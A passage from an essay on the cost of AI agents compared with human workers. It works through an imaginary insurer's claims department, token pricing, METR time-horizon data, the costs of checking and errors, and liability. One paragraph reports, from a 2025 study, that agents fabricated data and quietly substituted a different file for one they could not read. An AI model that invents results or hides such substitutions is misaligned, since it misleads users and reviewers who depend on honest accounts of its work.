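where n is the number of steps, s the tokens at the start and a the tokens that each step adds. For this claim the total is 200,000 + 475,000 = 675,000 tokens, while the model writes only 15,000. At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, reading costs $1.35 and writing costs 15 cents. One attempt at the claim therefore costs $1.50.

The second term in the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. A harder claim that takes 40 steps requires the model to read 2.35 million tokens and costs $5, more than three times the $1.50 cost of a 20-step claim. If OpenAI halved its prices while the insurer moved from 20-step claims to 40-step ones, each claim would still cost $2.50. *Agent Economics* (2026), a rough model of when agents pay for themselves, includes this growing record in its cost per step.

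Caching makes the problem much smaller. If Sol rereads old text at the cached price of 10 cents per million tokens, the 20-step claim costs about 33 cents and the 40-step claim about 74 cents. The higher figure of $1.50 is still sensible for planning, because real claims involve photographs, dead ends and software that returns far more text than needed.

Agents also cost more because people give them bigger jobs. If a handler costs $60 an hour and an agent does an hour of the handler's work for $3, the cost ratio is 5 per cent. If a better agent does a full eight-hour day of work for $24, the bill is eight times as high, but the cost ratio is still 5 per cent. In February 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that people were confusing this growth with a more worrying kind, in which a model improves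 by spending a larger share of the human cost on the same task. Going from $3 to $30 for an hour's work might buy a better result, but a second tenfold increase would take the cost to $300, five times what the handler costs.

The essay illustrated the distinction with invented curves and contains no new measurements, only an argument about how to read the data. Its guess was that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost. The exceptions it noted included the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably required much more spending.

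### Ord's hourly rates

Redwood Research was replying to *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published in December 2025. Ord had noticed that forecasters were extrapolating the trend in time horizons without asking what the work cost. He estimated that the number of tokens a leading model generates on a task had grown about 100,000-fold in seven years. If costs had grown faster than time horizons, he wrote, the trend would be "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible at great expense.

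The trend comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people for timed attempts at most of its more than a hundred tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the model's chance of success at any task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

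METR sets generous token limits, because it wants to know the best a model can do. Sometimes a model has used just enough tokens to reach its best score, and sometimes many times more, so METR's total spending is a poor measure of what the performance costs. Ord turned to a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results. It plots the time horizon that each model reaches against the amount it may spend on each task, with both axes on logarithmic scales. He then calculated

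hourly cost = budget per task ÷ time horizon

The hours measure how long a human would take to do the work, however quickly the model finishes. With a small budget, a model can barely begin, and extra money lengthens its horizon more than proportionally. At larger budgets, the returns diminish. Ord called the point between the two the sweet spot. There the hourly cost is lowest, and a 1 per cent larger budget lengthens the horizon by 1 per cent. The saturation point comes at a much larger budget, where lengthening the horizon by 1 per cent takes 10 per cent more money. Ord admitted that the 10 per cent figure was somewhat arbitrary, but some cut-off is necessary because the curve flattens gradually, with no natural end.

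These are the rates he read off the chart.

| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Best rate | $120 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
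| o3 (OpenAI) | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

On these figures, GPT-5 needs a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, which is 24 times the money for a task less than three times as long, and the model still fails half the time. Models on the chart with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

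He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that he had judged the correlations by eye, and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, even though his question called for it. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so expensive, and suspected that METR had based their cost estimates on o1, an older and more expensive model.

OpenAI charged six times as much per output token for o1 as for GPT-5. If METR's estimate used o1's price for GPT-5, the right figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks is nearer $20 an hour than $120. Since o3 and GPT-5 account for most of the upward slope, correcting their prices would flatten the trend considerably.

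### The same data, run by run

In 2026 a critic reanalyzed METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. Ord commented on a draft of the analysis. The critic estimated the cost of each run by multiplying its token count by the average of the model's input and output prices, then divided that by the cost of having a human do the same task. To compare models near the limit of their ability, the critic used only successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times each model's time horizon.

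For leading models, the median ratio of model cost to human wage cost was about 3 per cent. It showed no upward trend as the models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours, and it stayed well below 100 per cent on tasks short enough for the models to complete 80 per cent of the time.

A second test asked how far models would get if employers refused to pay much. The critic fitted one curve to the chance that a model completes a task of a given length, and another to the chance that a successful run stays within a spending cap, and then multiplied them:

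P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success)

The affordable time horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50 per cent. Caps ranged from a quarter of the human cost to a thirty-second, which for the insurer means $7.50 to 94 cents a claim. Tighter caps shortened the horizon somewhat, but among models released after 2024 it still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap. If high spending had been driving progress, the tightest cap should have slowed the doubling considerably.

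Ord got very different numbers from the same organisation's tests, and the critic attributes this to how METR calculates a horizon. METR fits one logistic curve to the results on all the tasks, so when a model completes some four-hour tasks, the whole curve shifts and the 50 per cent point rises, perhaps from 1.2 hours to 1.6. To complete those tasks, the model needs a per-task budget big enough for a four-hour task. Ord divided that budget by 1.6 hours, so on the critic's account he treated the budget for the longest tasks as the cost of an ordinary one.

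In METR's records, GPT-5 completed tasks that take a person one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29. An engineer at $120 an hour would charge at least $120 for the same work. Under Ord's method, GPT-5's horizon reaches that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. Across the models, the method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it can create or hide a trend, which weakens Ord's claim that costs are rising as well as his estimates of those costs.

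### How solid is the 3 per cent?

The critic's figure also has a weakness, because it is based mostly on successful runs. A model may succeed on tasks that are quick and cheap for it and fail on those that would have taken far more tokens. When the critic added the failed runs, the median cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but hardly changed for most other models.

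The cost of a finished task also includes the failed attempts that came before it. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR (2026) describes a measure called cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At a 50 per cent chance, the employer pays for two attempts on average, which raises a cost ratio of 3 per cent to 6 per cent. This calculation relies on the unsafe assumptions that somebody can tell a failure from a success and that another attempt has the same chance as the first. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The cost ratio is meaningless for the tasks it always failed, because no number of attempts produces a finished task.

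The human cost in the ratio is also uncertain. METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would take, because the people it hires come to each task without background, like a new recruit or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the company's software would work faster and so cost less, which would make the true ratio higher. But METR also combines human times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that an ordinary average would be about 25 per cent higher. Employers pay the full rate for slow hours, so the ordinary average is better for comparing costs, and it would lower the ratio from 3 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

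In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would put the cost ratio between 1.3 and 6.9 per cent. The pace of improvement was much less sensitive, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could still bias the doubling time.

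Needing two attempts per success raises the AI's cost to 6 per cent of the wage. Allowing for the error in human times raises it to 13.8 per cent, and comparing it with a worker who costs $60 an hour, instead of an engineer who costs $120, raises it to 27.6 per cent. That is far from "near zero", but even with every doubt resolved against AI, an employer would save nearly three quarters of the wage before paying for anything else.

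The critic's pricing method, however, may overstate costs. It averages the prices of tokens read and tokens written as if both were equally common, but agents mostly read. For the insurer's claim, it would give $4.14 instead of $1.50. The critic checked the assumption against a few tasks with known costs and found it reasonable, so the bias in METR's data may be smaller than in this example.

On balance the reanalysis is more convincing than Ord's reading, because it starts from the cost of particular runs on specific tasks, and because Ord's most alarming figures depend on prices he distrusted. It is strong evidence that software tasks that a model can complete cost far less than a wage. It is weaker evidence about other office work, where METR has found that time horizons grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length. The comparison is also getting harder to keep up to date. METR regards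 its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Work with no natural end

Ord was right that returns diminish, and newer METR data show where this still matters. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget below which an agent achieves more for the money than a person and above which the person achieves more.

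METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active volunteers and made a very rough estimate that each 1 per cent gain in training speed took around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The volunteers spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

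Agents started from the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve on it, but the gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and that the highest expenditure horizon was about $3,300. Past that amount, the next dollar was better spent on a person. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so once it has found the easy ones, running it again mostly covers the same ground.

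Tokens were also a small part of the expense. The agents tested their ideas on rented chips, and these experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. Free inference would have cut the total for those runs by 30 per cent at most. METR thinks its set-up encouraged wasteful experiments. The Decoder pointed out that several stronger models had come out since the ones METR tested, so the dollar figures are probably out of date.

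An insurance claim is a different sort of task because it ends when the insurer pays or refuses, and nobody will spend another $3,000 to settle it 1 per cent better. Payroll runs, invoices and routine letters also have a definite end, so the useful comparison for these tasks is the cost of reaching a fixed standard. Finding savings across a whole company, designing an insurance product and investigating a suspected fraud ring are open-ended, because there is always something more to try. An employer may well start such work with agents and then hand it to people, and cheaper tokens will do little to change that if the agents are no longer making progress.

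### The bills at Nvidia and Uber

Some companies' AI bills are surprisingly high if tasks cost a few per cent of a wage. In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at the chip maker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees", as Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) reported. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's VP of deep learning says AI workers are already 'far beyond'* pointed out that Catanzaro didn't specify whether he meant the total bill or the cost of a given amount of work. His statement would contradict the 3 per cent figure only if he meant the cost of a given amount of work. "Compute" also covers more than inference. A team that develops AI presumably spends heavily on training and experiments, as METR's agents did, while a claims department has no such expense.

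Uber is a better test, because its bill was for tools its engineers used in ordinary work. Fortune (2026) reported that the company spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after encouraging employees to use AI with a leaderboard that ranked teams by usage. Praveen Neppali Naga, the chief technology officer, said he was "back to the drawing board". By then, 95 per cent of Uber's engineers were using these tools, and agents were producing around 10 per cent of its code, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* (2026).

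A company's bill has three parts:

AI bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Uber spent a year's budget in four months, three times the planned rate, but the overrun alone doesn't show which of the three parts grew. The leaderboard and the 95 per cent suggest that most of the growth was in use. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, didn't find the overrun surprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become. Rising prices for the best models that spring may also have contributed.

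Uber responded by capping spending at $1,500 a month for each employee on each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An engineer who costs $120 an hour and works 1,600 hours a year costs $16,000 a month, so reaching the cap on one tool adds 9.4 per cent. The tool pays for itself if it saves 12.5 of the roughly 133 hours the engineer works each month. Uber would have withdrawn the tools if it thought AI was more expensive than engineers. The cap suggests that it doubted the value of its heaviest use.

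Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president, couldn't connect the company's growing use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. A leaderboard that ranks teams by AI use rewards them for using tokens, whether or not they finish anything. A company can easily waste a lot of cheap tokens, and without a count of finished tasks, nobody can work out from the bill how the cost of each task compares with a wage.

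An AI bill larger than the payroll can be a sign that AI is replacing people profitably. Amos Bar-Joseph, who runs the start-up Swan AI, boasted about his Anthropic bill on LinkedIn and said the company was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount". If AI costs 5 per cent as much as staff for the same work, AI spending exceeds the payroll once AI does more than 20 times as much work as the staff. The bear case ends with companies that run mostly on AI, and they would have that kind of bill.

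### What is left to save on a claim

The table shows what it costs to process the insurer's 20-step claim on different models at late-2026 list prices. It assumes that every model takes the same 20 steps, which understates the small model's cost.

| Model | Cost without caching | Share of the $30 wage cost | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.08 | 0.25% | $0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $1.50 | 5% | $0.33 |
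| Claude Fable 5.2 | $6.00 | 20% | $1.18 |

For work of this kind, the second premise already holds at today's prices, even with one of the most expensive models and no caching. At $1.50 a claim, inference for all 320,000 claims costs $480,000 a year, compared with $9.6 million in wages. If AI could fully process every claim, the insurer would save $28.50 on each, or $9.12 million a year, before the costs of errors and integration.

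Now suppose the price of inference falls tenfold again. The claim costs 15 cents and the insurer saves a further $1.35, which comes to $432,000 a year. If inference then became completely free, the extra saving would be $48,000, less than the cost of one handler. For any task, when the price of inference falls by a factor of k,

extra saving = cost ratio × wage cost × (1 − 1/k)

so the saving can never exceed the cost ratio times the wage cost. With a ratio of 5 per cent, the most that all future price cuts put together can add is 5 per cent of the wage.

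The bear case therefore depends less on "near zero" costs than its supporters suppose. Van Geelen argued on *Odd Lots* that a task too expensive for AI in one quarter may be cheap enough two quarters later. That applies where AI still costs about as much as the worker or more, which could be true of work that needs the best model and hundreds of steps. Further price cuts could also matter where wages are low. At $1.50 per half-hour task, AI costs half as much as a worker who earns $6 an hour, so a tenfold price cut would save another 45 per cent of the wage. For an American claims handler's work, AI is already cheap enough that further cuts would make little difference.

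Instead of saving $1.35 a claim from the tenfold price cut, the insurer could run the agent ten times on each claim for the same $1.50 and send the claim to a person whenever the answers disagree. That may be worth more than the saving, because at $500 an error, three extra mistakes in every thousand claims cost an average of $1.50 a claim.

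## Errors and the cost of checking

The third premise is that the work is reliable enough. How reliable it must be depends on what an error costs and how easily somebody can spot it. The imaginary insurer pays $1.50 for the inference to settle a claim, but a claim that the AI agent settles wrongly costs it $500, as much as the inference for 333 claims. A mediocre agent may be worth using if its mistakes are obvious, and even a good one may not be if nobody can tell when it has gone wrong.

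### The cost of an accepted claim

Suppose the agent processes each claim and a handler looks over the result. When the handler finds a fault, a person settles the claim again from scratch. Some faults get past the handler and cause a loss. The average cost per accepted task is then

C = c + v + (1 − p)dh + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

where c is the cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, p the agent's success rate, d the share of faults that the check catches, h the human cost of redoing the work, and L the loss from each missed fault.

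If the agent gets 80 per cent of claims right, and a six-minute check catches nine faults in ten, the average claim costs:

- $1.50 for inference
- $6 for checking
- $6.30 for redoing the claims with a detected fault (0.2 × 0.9 × $35)
- $10 for losses on the claims with a missed fault (0.2 × 0.1 × $500)

The total is $23.80 a claim, against $35 for a person, so the insurer saves almost $3.6 million a year. If tokens were free, the total would be $22.30. Raising the agent's success rate from 80 to 90 per cent would save $8.15 a claim, more than five times as much as free tokens would.

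The new arrangement saves money but makes service worse. Handlers working alone make 3,200 errors a year. Under the new arrangement the insurer makes nearly 7,000, including handlers' mistakes on the claims they redo. The arrangement still counts as a saving only because the insurer values each error at $500, and a customer whose valid claim it refuses may value the error differently. Checking and redoing claims would also keep 38 of the 100 handlers busy.

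The result is sensitive to some of these numbers and hardly at all to others. Each row of the table changes one number and holds the rest fixed, except that raising the cost of errors also raises the cost of human work.

| Change to the example | AI with a human check | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23.80 | $35.00 |
| Inference is free | $22.30 | $35.00 |
| The agent succeeds 95% of the time | $11.58 | $35.00 |
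| The check catches only half the faults | $61.00 | $35.00 |
| Each error costs $5,000 | $121.90 | $80.00 |

With the original numbers, the agent costs more than it saves if its success rate falls below about 66 per cent or if the check catches fewer than 78 per cent of its errors.

The insurer could also drop the check and save $6 a claim. At an 80 per cent success rate that would be a disaster, because the average claim would then cost $101.50. Each fault that a handler catches replaces a $500 loss with $35 of rework, so dropping the check pays only when the fault rate is below

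v ÷ [d(L − h)] = 6 ÷ (0.9 × 465) = 1.4 per cent

At that point a claim costs less than $9, and almost nobody in the department needs to look at it. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time would have to make about one-fourteenth as many mistakes to get there. The full bear case needs this level of reliability, which is close to the handlers' own accuracy of 99 per cent.

### What checking does to the savings

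AI agents can also attempt real work cheaply without producing a usable result cheaply. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared freelancers with four agent set-ups, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus, on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers were hired for each task. The agents cost 90.4 to 96.2 per cent less than the freelancers, which fits the low cost ratios measured on software tasks, but their work was worse.

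Some of the agents' faults were also hard to see. Agents made up data to produce a plausible result, and they sometimes fetched a different file when they could not read the user's. Similarly, a claims agent that could not open a photograph of a burnt kitchen might invent a repair estimate. A handler who spends six minutes on the claim would see a sensible figure in the right box. Such faults lower d, which does more damage in the example than a high token price.

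Using AI for help within their normal way of working made the freelancers 24.3 per cent more efficient, but handing the work over to it slowed them by 17.7 per cent, largely because they then had to check and debug the output. The exact percentages deserve little weight today because the sample is small, the workers chose how to use the tools, and the models date from 2025. Better models reduce the debugging, but someone still has to read the output.

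OpenAI estimated the cost of checking AI work in GDPval, a test it released in September 2025. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The expert's version cost an average of $361, and reviewing a version cost $86.

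Counting only the cost of producing the work, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. But reviewers rated its work at least as good as the expert's only about 39 per cent of the time. If an employer tried GPT-5 once, paid for the review and had the expert redo whatever fell short, the work was only 1.18 times cheaper, a saving of 15 per cent. If the employer kept retrying GPT-5 until a version passed, the work was 1.63 times cheaper, a saving of 39 per cent. Inference cost less than a dollar a task, so making it free would barely have changed these savings.

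GPT-5's score is out of date. OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and has released stronger models since. At the same prices and an 83 per cent success rate, trying the model once and redoing the failures would save 59 per cent. Even a perfect model would save only 76 per cent if an expert still reviewed every piece. The calculation also favours AI by assuming that the reviewer catches every fault, which sets d at 100 per cent and leaves out L.

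A benchmark score depends heavily on what counts as a task. In October 2025, a month after GDPval appeared, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 paid freelance projects, including animation, architecture and data work. The freelancers had spent about 29 hours on the average project. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's whole project in place of the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. At the time, the best model on GDPval equalled or beat the experts in nearly half of comparisons.

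Neither score comes from the agents of late 2026, but the gap between them is still informative. In GDPval, the model gets a clear brief and the files it needs, and produces one piece of work. A freelance project may require many pieces that fit together, and a client may reject the whole project if one piece is unusable. The freelance test is closer to what an employer buys when it replaces a person.

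### Success rates inside OpenAI

More recent figures come from OpenAI, which has a strong interest in making agents work. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finish tasks set by the company's own researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

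The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when they monitored training runs, and 25 per cent of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. At the insurer's costs, which require a success rate of about 66 per cent, only the monitoring would be worth handing over. The real thresholds will differ, because errors in serving code and missed warnings in training runs have their own costs.

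Better models may not explain all of the improvement since March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and people do learn which jobs to keep for themselves. The measurement is also indirect. For an earlier report in September, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge each task and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, a method it has since updated. The September report also included successes that needed human help, which an employer has to pay for. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

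OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, two and a half times the cost of an engineer working eight hours at $120 an hour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. But in interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

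These attitudes are consistent if the researchers are good at checking. They know the work, so they can quickly discard bad results and keep the good ones, which makes a success rate below half tolerable. An insurer that had dismissed its experienced claims handlers would find the same rate much harder to tolerate.

Some work is hard to check, even for experts. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes results that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. The length of coding and similar tasks that models can complete has kept growing exponentially, but the models did worse when the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

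The likely reason is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the developer's software rewards the successful ones. That works well when software can check whether code runs or a sum is right, and badly when success is vague or takes months to show. Insurance claims handling involves both kinds of work. Software can confirm that a policy was in force on the day of a fire, but whether the customer's account is believable is a matter of judgment, and the insurer may learn that the judgment was wrong only when a complaint arrives, if at all. The work that models do worst is therefore often the most expensive to check.

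### Why long tasks fail more often

Length matters because a long task offers more chances to go wrong. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple model fitted METR's results on research and engineering tasks. In this constant-failure-rate model, the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a human would take. Each extra minute multiplies the chance of success by the same number, so

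P(success) = 0.5^(t ÷ T)

where t is the length of the task and T is the agent's half-life, another name for its 50 per cent time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a two-hour task 25 per cent of the time and a four-hour task 6 per cent of the time.

In *Agent Economics* (February 2026), Margot Stakenborg worked out what this would mean for costs. In her main case, an agent with a half-life of five hours takes 80 steps, at 22 cents each, for every hour of human work. The person it competes with costs $150 an hour.

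| Length of task | Chance of success | Average attempts per success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87.1% | 1.1 | $43 | $150 |
| 8 hours | 33.0% | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 10.9% | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

A person's cost grows in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's grows exponentially, so the agent eventually becomes more expensive. Here that happens between 12 and 16 hours. Cheaper tokens don't increase that length much. A tenfold price cut would reduce the cost of the 40-hour task to about $24,000, still four times the person's. Doubling the half-life to ten hours would do more, because the agent would need 16 attempts instead of 256, at a total cost of about $15,000. Doubling it again would reduce the cost to $3,800, making the agent cheaper than the person.

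Half-lives have been growing fast. With a half-life of 16 hours, about the longest time horizon that METR thinks it can measure reliably, an agent would need 5.7 attempts at the 40-hour task, for $5,400. Counting only inference, the agent would cost slightly less than a person. But Stakenborg allowed only a little for human oversight. If a person spends eight hours reviewing each attempt, a fifth of the task's length, the review alone costs $1,200 per attempt and $6,800 per success, which is more than having the person do the work.

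The main objection to the model is that an agent's risk of failure may not be constant. Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data and found that agents become less likely to fail per minute as they get further into a task, much as a person does after getting to grips with it. Ord thought Hamilton was probably right, and Stakenborg revised her calculation within a day. The formula becomes

P(success) = 0.5^((t ÷ T)^k)

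where k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if the rate declines. Hamilton's estimates of k were roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people, although the data for individual models are noisy. With k at 0.7 and a half-life of five hours, an agent completes a 40-hour task 5.1 per cent of the time instead of 0.4 per cent, and a success costs about $13,700 in inference. That is more than twice the person's $6,000, but nothing like $243,000.

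But the correction makes the agent look worse on short tasks. For the same half-life, its chance of completing a one-hour task drops from 87 to 80 per cent, because more of the failures now come early. To do without the check, the insurer would need a fault rate below 1.4 per cent on half-hour claims. That would take an agent with a half-life of about 24 hours under the constant rate, or about 126 hours (three working weeks) with k at 0.7. If claims resemble METR's tasks, an agent has to be capable of very long tasks before an employer can leave it unchecked on short ones.

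Claims may not resemble METR's tasks. According to a brief summary in *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x*, MIT researchers collected 17,000 worker evaluations of AI on 3,000 job tasks and found that success depended only weakly on how long a task takes. If that is right, length is a poor guide to what makes office work difficult. A reader of Stakenborg's essay raised a different doubt, that METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs and so overstate how well agents would do outside well-defined work.

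Stakenborg listed some reasons why her model may overstate the cost of using agents. A failed attempt can leave useful work, which a person may finish faster than they could start again. Tests along the way catch mistakes before they spread. An employer can also split a long task into short ones. In her model, dividing a 24-hour task into four to eight parts cuts the agent's cost from 4.3 times the person's to between one and two times, including the cost of paying somebody to hand the work from one part to the next. But some work, such as planning a strategy, does not divide cleanly.

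The insurer's claims already come in half-hour pieces, so the exponential growth of costs does little to hinder automating them. It is a bigger problem for a company that AI runs unattended, because failures accumulate in the long projects a business depends on.

### Buying reliability with cheap tokens

Supporters of the bear case have a good answer to much of this. If inference costs so little, employers can buy more of it to get the answer right. Three attempts at a claim cost $4.50. If each has an 80 per cent chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. The insurer would appear to have cut its fault rate from 20 per cent to 0.8 per cent for an extra $3 per claim.

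But 99.2 per cent is the chance that the right answer is among the three, and the insurer still has to know which one. A programmer can run each version of the code against a set of tests, and a mathematician can give a formal proof to a program that accepts or rejects it. With a trustworthy automatic check like these, retries work nearly as well as the 99.2 per cent figure suggests, but no program can determine for certain whether an insurer should pay a disputed claim.

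The insurer can compare the three attempts. Suppose the only possible answers are to pay or refuse, and a person takes over whenever the attempts disagree. All three are right 51.2 per cent of the time and all three are wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, so 48 per cent of claims go to a person. The average cost per claim is $4.50 for inference, $16.80 for human work and $4 for losses. The total of $25.30 is slightly more than the $23.80 for one attempt and a human check.

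The method improves quickly as the agent becomes more accurate. At a success rate of 95 per cent, the attempts disagree on only 14 per cent of claims and the average cost is $9.55, compared with $11.58 for a single attempt that a handler checks. Real claims also have more than two possible outcomes, so three agents that each miscalculate a repair bill are unlikely to reach the same wrong sum.

The calculation doesn't hold if the attempts tend to make the same errors. Three runs of one model have the same training and read the same file. If the policy wording misleads the model in one run, it will probably do so in the others, much as GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt.

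Suppose the agent always gets a tenth of claims wrong, and these account for half of its errors. The other half occur at random among the remaining claims. A single attempt still succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of three attempts is right falls from 99.2 to 89.9 per cent. On one claim in ten, all three attempts agree on the wrong answer, so comparing them does not reveal the mistake. Using agreement as the check would then cost $64.45 a claim, including the cost of these undetected mistakes, which is nearly twice as much as a person.

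An AI checker has the same weakness. If it costs $1.50 and catches 90 per cent of faults, like the handler, the average cost falls to $19.30. If it shares half of the agent's blind spots and catches only 45 per cent, the cost rises to $61.15. Replacing the handler's check with the AI's pays only if the AI catches at least 85 per cent of faults. (Both kinds of checker will also reject some good work, which adds to the cost and which these figures leave out.)

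The insurer can reduce shared errors by using another developer's model as the checker, though models trained on much the same text may still make some of the same mistakes. Checks of a different kind are safer, such as using ordinary software to compare the payment with the policy limit, or calling the repairer to confirm that an invoice is genuine. Handlers could also check a random one in 20 claims, at an average of 30 cents a claim. That would not catch most faults, but it would measure the fault rate and how often the AI checker misses faults that people find. Without a measurement of this kind, the insurer cannot know whether the fault rate is below 1.4 per cent.

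Cheap inference therefore supports the third premise most where a reliable check already exists. It also helps with ordinary slips, which a second attempt is unlikely to repeat. It does little to correct a misunderstanding built into the model or the instructions, and the last few percentage points of accuracy tend to cost the most.

### Who pays for a mistake

The formula treats L as a loss to the insurer, and in general a company does answer to its customers for what its AI system does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A small-claims decision doesn't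 bind other courts, but this one rests on the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for promises made through its software.

The insurer might try to recover its losses from the developer. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid over some period, often a year. Under such a contract, the insurer could recover at most the $480,000 it spends on inference. The faults that get past its checks cost $3.2 million, so the developer would bear no more than 15 per cent of the loss even if the insurer won every dispute over blame. A developer that agreed to cover the whole loss would have to charge about $10 more per claim. The agreement would give the developer a strong reason to reduce errors, but it would not make the insurer's claims any cheaper to settle.

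An AI agent can also repeat the same error across many claims. If an exclusion comes up in 1 per cent of claims, a handler who misreads it gets 32 claims wrong in a year, and a colleague may notice. An agent that misreads it gets all 3,200 wrong, at a cost of $1.6 million, as much as all the handlers' errors put together. The affected customers have the same complaint against the same company, which makes it easier for them to sue together and for a regulator to step in. Legal costs and fines would then push the loss per error above $500.

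Lawmakers can also require a human decision regardless of the error rate. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified health professional, not an algorithm, to make any decision by a health insurer to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. An insurer under such a rule must keep paying for human review even if its AI agent makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

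## The cost of fitting AI into a company

An AI agent that settles claims at $23.80 each, including checks and errors, would save the imaginary insurer $11.20 a claim. But that figure assumes the agent can already open a customer's file, read the policy and send a payment to the accounts department. It can do none of these things when the insurer signs a contract with an AI provider. The fourth premise is that setting the agent up to do them is cheap. Falling token prices do little to lower the setup cost, because most of it pays for people's time.

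### What the insurer has to build

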